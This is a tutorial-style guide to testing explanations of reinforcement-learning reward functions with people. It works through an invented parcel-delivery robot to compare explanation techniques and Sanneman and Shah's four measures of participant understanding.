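# How to evaluate and compare explanations of reward functions with human-centred measures

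## Reward functions, their explanations and what it means for one to help

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an artificial agent does or brings about. The agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or any other software that acts step by step, aims to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning built on this idea, the agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the highest total reward. People who build, supervise or work alongside such an agent often need to know what its reward function favours. A reward explanation is anything they are given for this purpose, such as a list of what counts and how much, a video of the agent at work, or a chart of the rewards it expects from each possible action. Researchers can only find out whether an explanation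 helps by testing it with people.

Reward functions need explaining because they usually leave something out. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanations are worth having when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores how likely patients are to keep to the treatment. They consider explanations unnecessary when a system's errors have no serious consequences, or when long use has shown the system to be trustworthy.

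### Features, weights and returns

An agent encounters a series of situations, called states. A feature is a measurable aspect of a state that the reward depends on. A weight is a number that determines how much a feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a policy can assign one action to each state or give probabilities over several. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it.

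The simplest reward functions are linear, and Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, confine their work to these:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the feature values in situation s, and w lists their weights. The dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results.

Take an invented robot that delivers parcels in an office building. It earns +10 for each parcel delivered, −5 for each spill and −1 for each corridor segment travelled, so w = (10, −5, −1). A step in which it covers one segment and hands over a parcel has φ(s) = (1, 0, 1) and earns 10 − 1 = 9. A step of plain travel has φ(s) = (0, 0, 1) and earns −1. The robot's best run delivers 3 parcels over 10 segments with no spill. Three of its steps earn 9 and seven earn −1, which makes 20. Because the reward is linear,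 counting first and multiplying afterwards gives the same answer: 10 × 3 − 5 × 0 − 1 × 10 = 20. (Many real agents also discount later rewards, so that a parcel now is worth more than a parcel in an hour. This robot does not.)

This reward is comparatively easy to explain because a whole run can be summarised by three counts. Many other rewards are harder to explain. Sanneman and Shah point out that a person may be unable to keep many features in mind at once, and that the features a deep neural network uses may mean nothing to a human reader, in which case printing the weights doesn't help.

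### What behaviour leaves open

However long a supervisor watches the robot, they may not learn how its reward function treats spills. If the robot works on a level floor where nothing can tip over, the spill count is zero on every possible run. The spill weight could then be −5, −500 or even +5 without changing the total reward for any run.

Now the building opens a steep ramp, which cuts the trip from 10 segments to 6 but always causes one spill. With a spill weight of −5, the ramp run scores 30 − 5 − 6 = 19, so the robot stays on the longer route, which scores 20. With a spill weight of −2, the ramp run scores 22, so the robot takes the ramp. The two routes tie at a weight of −4. Robots with these two spill weights behaved identically on the level floor, but they take different routes once the ramp opens.

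Other differences never show in the robot's behaviour. Doubling every weight, to (20, −10, −2), doubles every return, so the ranking of runs stays the same in this building and in any other. When choices do carry information about a weight, they usually reveal only a range. If the third parcel adds 4 segments to the trip, the robot will fetch it for any parcel weight above 4, so an observer who sees this learns that the weight is more than 4, but not that it is 10. A sensible test of a person's understanding therefore has to accept the doubled weights but catch the wrong spill weight, because only the wrong spill weight makes a practical difference.

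Agents that learn from people face the same ambiguity. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023) deals with agents that infer a reward function from observations. Several reward functions can fit what the agent observed, it may settle on one that departs from the original intent, and acting on that one can be risky. Demonstrations can still be useful as explanations, but someone has to choose informative ones. A viewer learns more about spills from a single clip of the robot at the ramp than from a hundred clips from the level floor.

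Conversely, Sanneman and Shah warn that people who understand every feature and weight may still fail to turn them into a good plan. The sum is short for the ramp, but few people could do it in their heads for thirty features and a large site. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found some evidence of this split in data from human participants. She ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, on four measures of agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's. The analysis produced two components, feature alignment (agreement on which features count and how much) and policy alignment (agreement on which behaviour the reward favours).

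### Faithful, understood, useful

Asking whether an explanation works combines three questions that can have different answers: whether it is faithful to the reward function, whether a person understands it, and whether that person can then do something better.

If a card on the delivery robot read "Avoids spills above everything else", every visitor would understand it at once, but it would be false, because at −5 per spill the robot will accept one to save 6 segments. A printout of the three weights under the engineers' variable names would be faithful but unreadable. Most visitors would understand the same weights in plain words, though some would still not foresee what happens at the ramp.

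In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) distinguish between similar notions. They define fidelity as how closely an explanation matches what the model does, relevancy as its ability to give insight to a particular audience, and cognitive load as the mental resources a task takes. They concede that relevancy and cognitive load are hard to measure but call assessing them invaluable. They also warn against explanations that are plausible but not valid, because these may increase people's trust without justifying it. A study that measured only whether participants understood the explanation, or trusted the robot more afterwards, could well rank the false card first. Faithfulness has to be checked separately, which requires only the reward function and no participants.

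An explanation that shows an agent's behaviour can also misrepresent its reward function, because training sometimes fails to produce an agent that maximises the reward. If a clumsy robot spills twice per run, a video of it accurately records its behaviour, but a viewer would reasonably conclude that the reward function barely penalises spills. Such an explanation therefore needs to be compared with the reward function as well as with the behaviour.

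*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) discusses usefulness in terms of actionability, defined as the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour. This definition is too broad on its own, since the false card also changes behaviour by leading people to load the robot with open cups of coffee. The paper solves this problem by also requiring researchers to measure what people do against goals set beforehand for the system and its audience.

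### Three levels of evaluation

How close to real use must a test come? Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels, and they differ a great deal in cost.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no humans. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains, and computes it. For the delivery robot, that might mean counting the items on an information sheet. These scores are quick to compute and need no ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the stand-in reflects actual quality, and perhaps also when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

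Human-grounded evaluation asks people to do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants can be lay people, which makes the pool larger and the study cheaper. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the system will do with a given input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for it to do something else (counterfactual simulation). In forward simulation, for example, an online volunteer might read the robot's weights and then guess whether it will take the ramp.

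Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks, such as the building's staff working out why the robot keeps blocking the loading bay. It provides the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with a baseline of how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

Simplified tasks and formal scores are useful only if they reflect how well explanations work in real tasks. A sheet with 5 features is shorter than one with 20, but whether it helps depends on what its reader has to decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want real tasks to shape the simplified ones, and formal scores to reflect performance in real settings.

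### From a purpose to what the user must know

Reward explanations have at least three uses. Sanneman and Shah start from one of these, value alignment, in which a person teaches their goals to an agent. Only the person knows the true reward function, and the agent has to infer it through interaction. Ideally, the person would choose the most instructive examples, but this requires tracking what the agent has inferred so far, and Sanneman and Shah doubt that people can always do that unaided. In the two-way version, which the thesis calls Transparent Value Alignment, the person teaches the agent and explanations show the person what the agent has inferred.

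The delivery robot example shows how this feedback helps. Suppose the robot has learned the weights (10, −2, −1), where −2 is the spill weight, from demonstrations on the level floor. If its owner sees only good runs, she might keep giving level-floor demonstrations indefinitely, and none would provide information about spills. If she sees the spill weight, she can demonstrate the longer route around the ramp once. That route has a reward of 20, and the ramp has a reward of 24 plus the spill weight, so the longer route is better only if the spill weight is below −4. This one demonstration rules out the learned weight of −2, though it doesn't establish that the weight is −5.

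Gyevnar and Towers concentrate on two other purposes, debugging and teaming. Debugging means confirming before release that an agent behaves as expected and investigating faults afterwards. Teaming happens in between, when people oversee an agent, get support from it or share a task with it. They add that an explanation designed for a researcher tracing a fault will not help end users judge how far to trust the agent. Which explanation is best therefore depends on who it is for and what they need it for.

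To get from a purpose to the information it requires, researchers have borrowed from human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines. The borrowed concept is situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites Endsley's definition of 1988, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what state they will be in shortly. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, build a method on it. One works out what a user in a given role needs to know at each level, and then judges an explanation by whether it meets those needs. For the delivery robot the lists might look like this:

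| Purpose | Perceive | Comprehend | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching it one's goals | The weights it has inferred so far | Where they differ from the owner's own | Which choices the difference would change |
| Debugging | What it did in the faulty run, and the reward it was trained on | Which term made the faulty run score well | Where else the same term will cause trouble |
| Working beside it | Where it is heading now | Why it is going the long way round | Whether it will take the ramp next time |

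The engineer who debugs the robot needs to know the figure −5, but a colleague who shares the corridor doesn't, as long as she can predict which way the robot will turn.

Each cell also yields test questions. The established way to ask them is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter pauses a scenario and questions the participant about it. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used a SAGAT questionnaire with questions for every level to find out which levels different explanation techniques support. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* applied a version adapted to explainable AI in an online study with 100 participants, who watched replays of drives on public roads in Las Vegas. Using real recordings partly addresses the long-standing complaint that results from driving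 simulators may not carry over to the road, although the participants were still watching a screen and did not have to supervise a car.

### How rarely researchers have asked people

Most explanation methods for reinforcement learning have not been tested with users. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 includes 238 that fall squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, and 55 of these (23%) include a user study of their method. Wells and Bednarz had already criticised the shortage of user testing in 2021, after reviewing 25 studies.

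The published figure for explainable AI as a whole is far lower. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the literature for terms related to human testing and examined 237 papers. About 54% of these reported an evaluation with people, or about 0.7% of all explainable AI papers. Saulières's figure for reinforcement learning is about thirty times higher, but the two are not directly comparable. Saulières counted within a set of papers that each propose or use a method, whereas the 0.7% rests on a keyword search over an entire field, which can miss studies that describe their participants in other words.

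Even the 23% figure probably overstates how well the field tests explanations with people, because a user study may only ask participants how they liked the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers find such ratings common among studies that involve people, and object that they measure users' opinions rather than whether the explanation works for a given problem. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for this concern in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They asked 100 people to work out from explanations which goal a game-playing agent was pursuing, and participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right.

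Studies of reward explanations are a small part of an already small body of work. When Sanneman and Shah surveyed this work in 2021, they found experiments that compared two or three techniques in one setting, but none that compared a broad range of techniques across several settings. Sanneman's thesis has since reported a series of such experiments.

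## Choosing which explanation techniques to compare

Sanneman and Shah sort reward explanations into two families. Feature-space techniques present the features in the reward and the weight of each. Policy-space techniques present behaviour, such as clips of the agent, with some indication of how good its actions are. Both are meant to convey what the reward counts and what that means for action. Each family has three sub-types, which gives a researcher six candidates to start with for a linear reward. Newer techniques add to the list, and some don't fit neatly into either family.

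### Features and weights

The simplest option is to print the entire reward function. For the delivery robot, this produces a card with three lines: parcel delivered +10, spill −5, corridor segment −1. The card doesn't describe the building, so a reader who doesn't know that the ramp saves 4 segments and always causes one spill can't work out which way the robot will go.

If the reward has thirty features, a designer may prefer to show a subset, but sensible rules for choosing one can give different results. Suppose the robot's card has room for two lines. Ranking features by size of weight keeps parcels and spills. Ranking them by contribution to the robot's usual run keeps parcels (30 points) and travel (−10) and drops spills (0). Someone with the parcels-and-travel card works out 24 for the ramp and 20 for the corridor, and so predicts the wrong turn. The parcels-and-spills card leads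 to the right prediction here, but its reader will expect the robot to cross the whole site for one parcel, when it skips any parcel that adds more than 10 segments.

A recent alternative is to choose the features the robot is uncertain about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people keep a feature steady across their demonstrations if they care about it, while features they neglect vary widely. The robot measures how much each feature varies and compares this with the variation for simulated agents that either pursue or ignore the feature. It then names the features it is uncertain about in a fixed sentence. If the delivery robot's owner took anywhere from 10 to 25 segments to make the same deliveries, the robot might say, "I am uncertain about how to handle corridor distance." The message contains no weights and omits the features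 the robot is already confident about. The method also can't learn whether a feature matters from demonstrations in which it never varies, such as the spill count on the level floor. It then relies on a prior guess about which features matter, which Merker and colleagues take from a language model.

The last feature-space option is abstraction, which merges features into broader concepts. Sanneman and Shah planned to define the concepts in advance and fit their weights by regression. This shortens the card, but merging features carelessly can make the robot's choices impossible to predict. Suppose a designer merges spills and segments into "trouble" and counts one point for each. The corridor then has 10 points of trouble and the ramp has 7. Both routes deliver three parcels, so any negative weight on trouble favours the ramp, but the robot takes the corridor. Counting each spill as 5 points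 fixes this, because the corridor still has 10 points and the ramp now has 11. Merging is therefore safe when the concept combines the features in the ratio of their weights, though readers still can't see that ratio.

### Demonstrations and summaries of behaviour

Trajectory demonstrations show one or more complete runs. Sanneman and Shah chose the best and the worst possible run as a simple baseline. In its best run, the delivery robot delivers three parcels over 10 segments, and in its worst it might circle the building and spill coffee at every turn. Viewers learn that parcels are good and spills are bad, but not how many segments a spill is worth.

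Better-chosen runs can narrow this down. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) models how a person infers a reward function from examples of optimal behaviour, and uses the model to choose examples that make the correct function more probable. For the delivery robot, such a method might pick one clip where the robot avoids a ramp that would save 4 segments, and another where it accepts a spill on a ramp that saves 8. A viewer who knows the routes can conclude that the penalty for a spill is between 4 and 8 times the penalty for a segment. Someone who doesn't reason as the model assumes may learn much less from the same clips.

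Policy summaries are for agents that meet too many situations for a few full runs to cover. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments where the agent's choice has large consequences. It relies on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q(s,a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action:

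I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), taken over the available actions a

The algorithm runs simulations and computes this gap at every step. It stores states in a list of fixed size. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the one with the smallest gap only if the new state's gap is larger. The algorithm also saves the states around each selected state, because a single state is hard to interpret without context. In experiments on the game Mrs. Pacman, Amir and Amir used 5 clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulations. They also built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to avoid showing nearly the same scene in every clip. It compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one if the new state has the larger gap.

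A HIGHLIGHTS summary of the delivery robot might not include the ramp at all, because HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gap between their highest and lowest Q-values. At the junction, the corridor has a Q-value of 20 and the ramp 19, so the gap is 1. Suppose the robot also passes the mailroom just before it closes. Going in leads to the usual run worth 20, while driving past leaves the robot with nothing to deliver and a total of 0, so the gap is 20. HIGHLIGHTS therefore ranks the mailroom far above the junction, even though the junction is where a viewer would learn about spills. Choices between nearly equal options reveal the most about the relative size of two weights, but HIGHLIGHTS ranks them low.

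Amir and Amir point out another weakness: the worst action may be one that no agent would consider. If the junction also opened onto a stairwell, where the robot would fall after one segment and end its run at −1, the gap there would rise to 21. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided this problem in their Pacman experiment by subtracting the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest.

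Clips also leave viewers to find the pattern themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) use a language model to find the pattern and write a text summary of it. For the delivery robot, the summary could be "delivers every parcel and takes the corridor even when the ramp is shorter". Participants in their user study preferred such summaries to clips. However, the language model can misdescribe the behaviour, so a researcher who includes text summaries has to check them against the runs they describe.

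### Splitting the expected reward into parts

A Q-value of 20 gives no clue to what the 20 consists of. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned into an explanation technique, has the agent learn a separate Q-value for each component c of the reward. The parts add up to the whole:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), summed over the components c

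At the junction, the delivery robot's parts look like this:

| Component | Corridor | Ramp | Corridor minus ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Spills | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Travel | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| Total | 20 | 19 | +1 |

The right-hand column is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation, which they draw as a bar chart. The column shows that the robot takes the corridor because avoiding a spill (+5) outweighs the extra travel (−4), and that parcels don't affect the choice.

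A chart with a dozen components is hard to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. They first add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which total 4 in this example, and then add its advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds that total. Avoiding the spill is enough. To show that every selected advantage is needed, they remove the smallest one and find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Avoiding the spill is the only selected advantage, so removing it leaves zero, which travel alone outweighs. The explanation therefore includes spills and travel but not parcels. With three components, this is only slightly shorter than the full chart, but the Dota 2 game environment they mention has more than ten.

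The bars don't show the weights, since a travel bar of −10 could mean ten segments at −1 or five at −2. Septon and colleagues encountered a related problem in Pacman, where an ordinary pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. The agent trained on these rewards without further weighting still concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze contains so many of them. A participant who assumes the tallest bar has the largest weight would correctly describe what this agent pursues but get its reward function wrong.

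How the agent learns the components matters too. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) trains each component as if it alone will decide all later actions. If the delivery robot can stop at any time, HRA will calculate the travel value as if the robot stops after the first segment, and the parcel value as if it makes three deliveries. The corridor's bars would then read 30, 0 and −1, a total of 29 that no run can achieve. In a small test world, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw an HRA agent stand next to a treasure and push against a wall, because its gold component predicted that it would collect gold later if the episode continued. Their own method, decomposed reward Q-learning, first determines which action is best overall and then updates every component as if the agent will take that action. They prove that the components converge to their correct values when the values are stored in a table.

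Septon and colleagues used HRA to train the agents for their user studies. They checked in one environment that HRA learned about as well as training without decomposition, but Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that the parts can be wrong even when the agent performs well. Before showing participants bars for these parts, a researcher should compare each part with the average reward of that type that the agent collects over many runs.

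Two techniques extend the idea. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each part by time, so a chart for the ramp could show the spill in the first segment and the parcels in the second, fourth and sixth. *TalkToAgent* (2025) removes some of the manual work by having a language model read the reward function's code, identify its components and rewrite the code to return each one separately. This only works if the reward exists as readable code.

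### Pairing a run with an altered run

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes counterfactual trajectories. The viewer sees part of a run next to an altered version that starts in the same state but continues with different actions, along with the average reward per step that the reward function assigns to each.

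Suppose the delivery robot covers 4 segments and delivers a parcel, earning 6 in total, or 1.5 per step. In the altered version, it bumps over a door sill and spills, earning 1 in total, or 0.25 per step. The difference of 1.25 per step over 4 steps is 5, and since only the spill count changed, the viewer can work out the spill weight. No other behaviour-based technique described so far makes this calculation possible.

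Most possible alterations would teach a viewer much less, so Wehner and colleagues score candidate pairs on six criteria adapted from earlier research on counterfactual explanations:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two rewards, in either direction |
| Proximity | Similar states and actions in both versions |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of difference unlike those of earlier pairs |
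| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | A high reward for the altered version relative to the original |
| Sparsity | Short versions |

They rescale each criterion to between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum. Since nobody knows in advance which weights suit a given user, they propose a calibration phase that tries random sets of weights and keeps the set that produces the most informative pairs. The criteria can conflict. For example, the spill at the door sill gives the pair a high validity score but a low realisticness score, because a robot trained on this reward would avoid the spill.

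Two algorithms search for high-scoring pairs. Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization builds a tree of continuations from every state of the original run. It plays branches out at random, scores the finished pairs and explores the promising branches further, skipping actions that the policy would almost never take. Deviate and Continue, a simpler method, starts from each state in turn, forces a few departures from the original (three in the experiments), lets the policy carry on and stops both versions at a random point. It then keeps the best pair. A third procedure, the baseline, picks the starting state and all actions at random. In a simulated fire rescue, a computer model standing in for a person learned from such pairs to predict the reward better, though not perfectly.

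Cutting the longer version in a pair to match the shorter one can hide later rewards. Suppose the corridor route delivers its parcels in segments 4, 7 and 10, and is cut to six segments to match the ramp route. The viewer then sees the corridor earn 4, or 0.67 per segment, while the ramp earns 3.17 per segment. A viewer would conclude that the reward favours the ramp, although the complete corridor run earns 20 and the complete ramp run earns 19.

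### Rewards without readable features

Each item on the delivery robot's card has a name, such as "spill". If the reward function were instead a neural network that scores camera images, it would have thousands or millions of weights, none of which would correspond to a named feature. This would rule out both the full and shortened cards, and reward decomposition too if the network outputs a single number. Clips, policy summaries and counterfactual trajectories would still be available because they don't need named features. All three require a trained agent, and counterfactual trajectories also require computing the reward for both versions of a run.

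Researchers can also probe the network directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the reward, and then tested their guesses on handmade images. They trained a network on a small grid world in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The maps suggested that the network was not using the goal's position before the move. When they removed the goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1, and when they added a second one, it gave roughly 0 even though the agent had reached a goal. The network had learned to give a high reward whenever no goal block was visible. In the game Seaquest, another network relied mostly on the score display.

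Another approach is to simplify the reward before showing it. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) use the fact that rewards that look very different can rank all policies identically. Suppose the delivery robot's reward is −1 per segment, and an engineer adds −1 for every segment away from its dock and +1 for every segment back. The additions cancel on any round trip, so the best run stays the best, but a chart of the reward now shows −2 for outward travel and 0 for the return, which could mislead a reader into thinking the direction matters. Jenner and Gleave search these equivalent rewards for the simplest one by some measure, such as smoothness, which here restores −1 in both directions. They recommend trying several measures because none captures everything that makes a reward readable. The method recovered simple rewards that they had disguised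 by hand, but rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations stayed noisy. In a simple driving task, they think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, in which case removing it would make the explanation worse.

The same problem arises with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Recent work tries to recover readable features from them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward model around a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents internal activity as a combination of a few features, so that people can trace each score to features they can interpret. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model to find safety-related features. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) instead explains a high score by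 identifying the training examples that contributed to it. This kind of explanation belongs in neither of Sanneman and Shah's families.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe in a short phrase what a reward model rewards in an answer. They test each phrase by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, then rescoring both. The phrase passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, 38% to 48% of phrases passed both tests after full training, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without such training. Most phrases from the trained explainers therefore still failed at least one test, and a researcher who shows participants unfiltered phrases would be testing many explanations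 that aren't true of the reward model.

### When the policy and the reward come apart

Clips, summaries and decomposition bars all describe the trained agent, so, like the video of the clumsy robot, they mislead when that agent pursues the reward badly. Michaud et al. and Jenner and Gleave both point out that when a trained agent behaves badly, an observer can't tell whether the reward function is wrong or the training failed.

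Suppose the delivery robot has never learned that the ramp causes spills. Its bars for the ramp show 30 for parcels, 0 for spills and −6 for travel, for a total of 24, so it takes the ramp and spills the coffee. The bars explain the choice correctly, but a viewer who watches the spill and sees no penalty in the chart will conclude that the reward function doesn't penalise spills, when its weight on them is still −5.

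Good behaviour can also hide a faulty reward function. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on their faulty goal-block reward, and these agents earned almost the same reward as agents trained on the true one, even in a new world with two goals, so clips of the two groups would have looked much alike. The fault would matter in a world containing an object that deletes all goal blocks, because the faulty reward would lead the agent straight to it.

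In small environments, one remedy is to use planning to compute the best run under the reward function, and to show that run instead of one by the trained agent. Another is to print the reward next to each clip, so that viewers can see that a run with two spills scored badly. Counterfactual trajectories already show the reward, so they are less vulnerable to poor training than other behaviour-based techniques, although the policy still influences which runs appear. A colleague who only has to predict the robot's route needs no remedy, because she has to predict its mistakes too.

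### Selecting the candidates

Which techniques to compare depends on the purpose and on whether the reward function has readable features. The pairings below are based on what each technique requires and displays, but a study would still have to test them.

| Purpose | Few readable features | Many readable features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the agent one's goals | Full list of weights | Features it is unsure about; informative demonstrations | Counterfactual trajectories |
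| Debugging | Full list of weights; decomposition bars | Minimal sufficient explanations; abstractions | Saliency maps with handmade inputs; simplified equivalent rewards; counterfactual trajectories |
| Working beside the agent | Clips of the trained agent | Policy summaries, as clips or text | Policy summaries, as clips or text |

It is useful to compare techniques from more than one family, because an explanation that answers one question may not answer another. Michaud and colleagues give a reason to favour direct explanations of the reward, which is that goals tend to be simpler than the means of achieving them. In an example they borrow from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. But knowing the destination doesn't help a pedestrian who wants to know whether the car is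 about to turn left.

Sanneman and Shah predicted that feature-space techniques would do better when the features are few and readable and the environment is simple, and that policy-space techniques would do better when the features, the reward or the environment is complex. A study of only one of these families can't test that prediction. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), for instance, showed 124 participants saliency maps and decomposition bars, neither of which presents the reward's weights. Sanneman and Shah therefore planned to take one technique from each of their six sub-types, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* later compared a broad range of techniques in scenarios of varying complexity.

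Combinations of techniques are also worth including if the study tests their components separately. Septon and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS to select moments and decomposition bars to explain them. They showed participants either important or merely frequent moments, with or without bars, so that they could attribute a benefit to the selection, the bars or both. For the delivery robot, a reasonable first set would be the three-line card, the bars at the ramp junction, two clips chosen to show upper and lower bounds on the spill weight, and the bars and clips together. There are only three features, so abstraction can be left for a more complicated robot.

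## Testing what people know about features, weights and the behaviour they favour

Sanneman and Shah found that earlier experiments had no standard method for measuring what participants learned from an explanation. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes asked people to rate how helpful, sociable and intelligent a robot seemed after it explained its reward function. Wang, Pynadath and Hill measured how well people and an agent performed as a team, and how many of the people's decisions were correct. Sanneman and Shah proposed giving every participant the same four tests and comparing the results. Two of the tests cover features and weights, and two cover behaviour.

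### The four tests

In the free response test, participants describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, which factors it considers and how important each factor is relative to the others. The researcher then codes the answer, which means turning it into a set of features and a set of pairwise rankings such as "parcels count more than distance". The score compares these items with the ones in the robot's real reward function:

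FR = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

H is the participant's set of features and rankings, and R is the robot's. The numerator is the number of items in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A participant who gets everything right and adds nothing false scores 1.

Feature sub-selection (FS) gives participants a list of features instead of a blank page. Only some of the features are in the reward function, and the rest are decoys. Participants pick the ones they think matter and give each a relative weight. The formula is the same as for free response.

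Preference elicitation (PE) shows participants several runs and asks which is best. The correct answer is the run with the highest reward, and the score is the share of correct answers:

PE = correct choices / all choices

Sanneman and Shah select these questions by maximum information gain, a method they take from Bıyık and colleagues. A question scores well if plausible reward functions imply clear but conflicting answers to it. A choice between a good run and a terrible one would score badly, because almost any idea of the reward leads to the same answer.

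In the best demonstration test (BD), participants produce the run they believe is optimal, for example by drawing a route on a map. The score depends on regret, which is the difference in reward between the best possible run and the participant's run:

BD = 1 − [R(best) − R(human)] / R(best)

Sanneman and Shah divide by R(best) to put this test on the same scale as the other three, then add the scores with equal weight. The feature composite is F = FR + FS, the policy composite is P = PE + BD, and the overall composite is C = F + P. The maximum is 2 for F and P and 4 for C.

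It makes sense to give the free response test first. The feature sub-selection test lists every real feature, so a participant who has seen it may mention spills without having learned about them from the explanation.

### One participant's scores

Suppose a participant, Mira, watches clips of the delivery robot on the level floor. When asked how the robot makes decisions, she writes, "It tries to deliver as many parcels as possible. It also likes short trips, but that matters less." A coder finds two features and one ranking in this answer.

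The robot's reward function has six items to compare these with. Three are the features (parcels, spills and distance). The other three are rankings by size of weight: parcels (10) outrank spills (5), parcels outrank distance (1), and spills outrank distance. Mira's three items are all among the six, so FR = 3/6 = 0.50.

She then sees a list of eight features, five of them decoys. She picks parcels, distance and the decoy "noise", and ranks them in that order. Her ranking also gives six items, but only parcels, distance and "parcels above distance" match the robot's. Together, the two sets contain nine different items, so FS = 3/9 = 0.33.

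For preference elicitation, Mira compares ten pairs of runs on the level floor and gets eight right, so PE = 0.80. Both mistakes come from her belief about noise, which leads her to choose a longer route that passes fewer occupied offices. She makes the same mistake when she draws her own route, which delivers all three parcels but takes 13 segments instead of 10. Her route earns 30 − 13 = 17 and the best possible route earns 20, so BD = 1 − 3/20 = 0.85.

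Mira's composites are F = 0.83, P = 1.65 and C = 2.48. Judging by the two behavioural tests, she understands this robot rather well. These tests picked up her false belief about noise, but they could not show that she had missed spills entirely, because nothing can spill on the level floor. Only the feature tests reveal this gap, and a researcher has to read her answers to find it, because a score of 0.33 doesn't show what she got wrong.

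### Problems with the feature scores

Very different mistakes can produce the same feature score. A participant who picks all three features the robot's reward depends on (parcels, spills and distance) but ranks them in reverse order also shares three items out of nine with the robot, and so scores 0.33. Mira, by contrast, correctly ranked the features she knew about.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either, because the formula uses only the order of the relative weights participants give. Someone who believes the spill weight is −2 but knows the other two weights has the order right, so she scores 1 and still predicts the wrong turn at the ramp. Ranking weights by size also ignores their sign, so a participant who thinks spilling coffee raises the reward could score 1. Researchers can fix this by asking whether each feature raises or lowers the reward and counting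 the answer as another item.

The correct order also depends on the units. If the engineers measured distance in hallways of 8 segments each, its weight would be −8 and distance would outrank spills. The robot would not have changed, but the score of a participant who ranks parcels first, spills second and distance third would drop from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024), a paper on how robots learn rewards from people, warns that simple comparisons of weights correlate poorly with differences in the behaviour that two reward functions produce.

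A question about trade-offs avoids several of these problems. A researcher could ask, "How many extra segments would the robot travel to avoid one spill?" The correct answer is up to 5, even if the engineers double every weight. Mira would answer 0, and a participant who believes the spill weight is −2 would answer 2.

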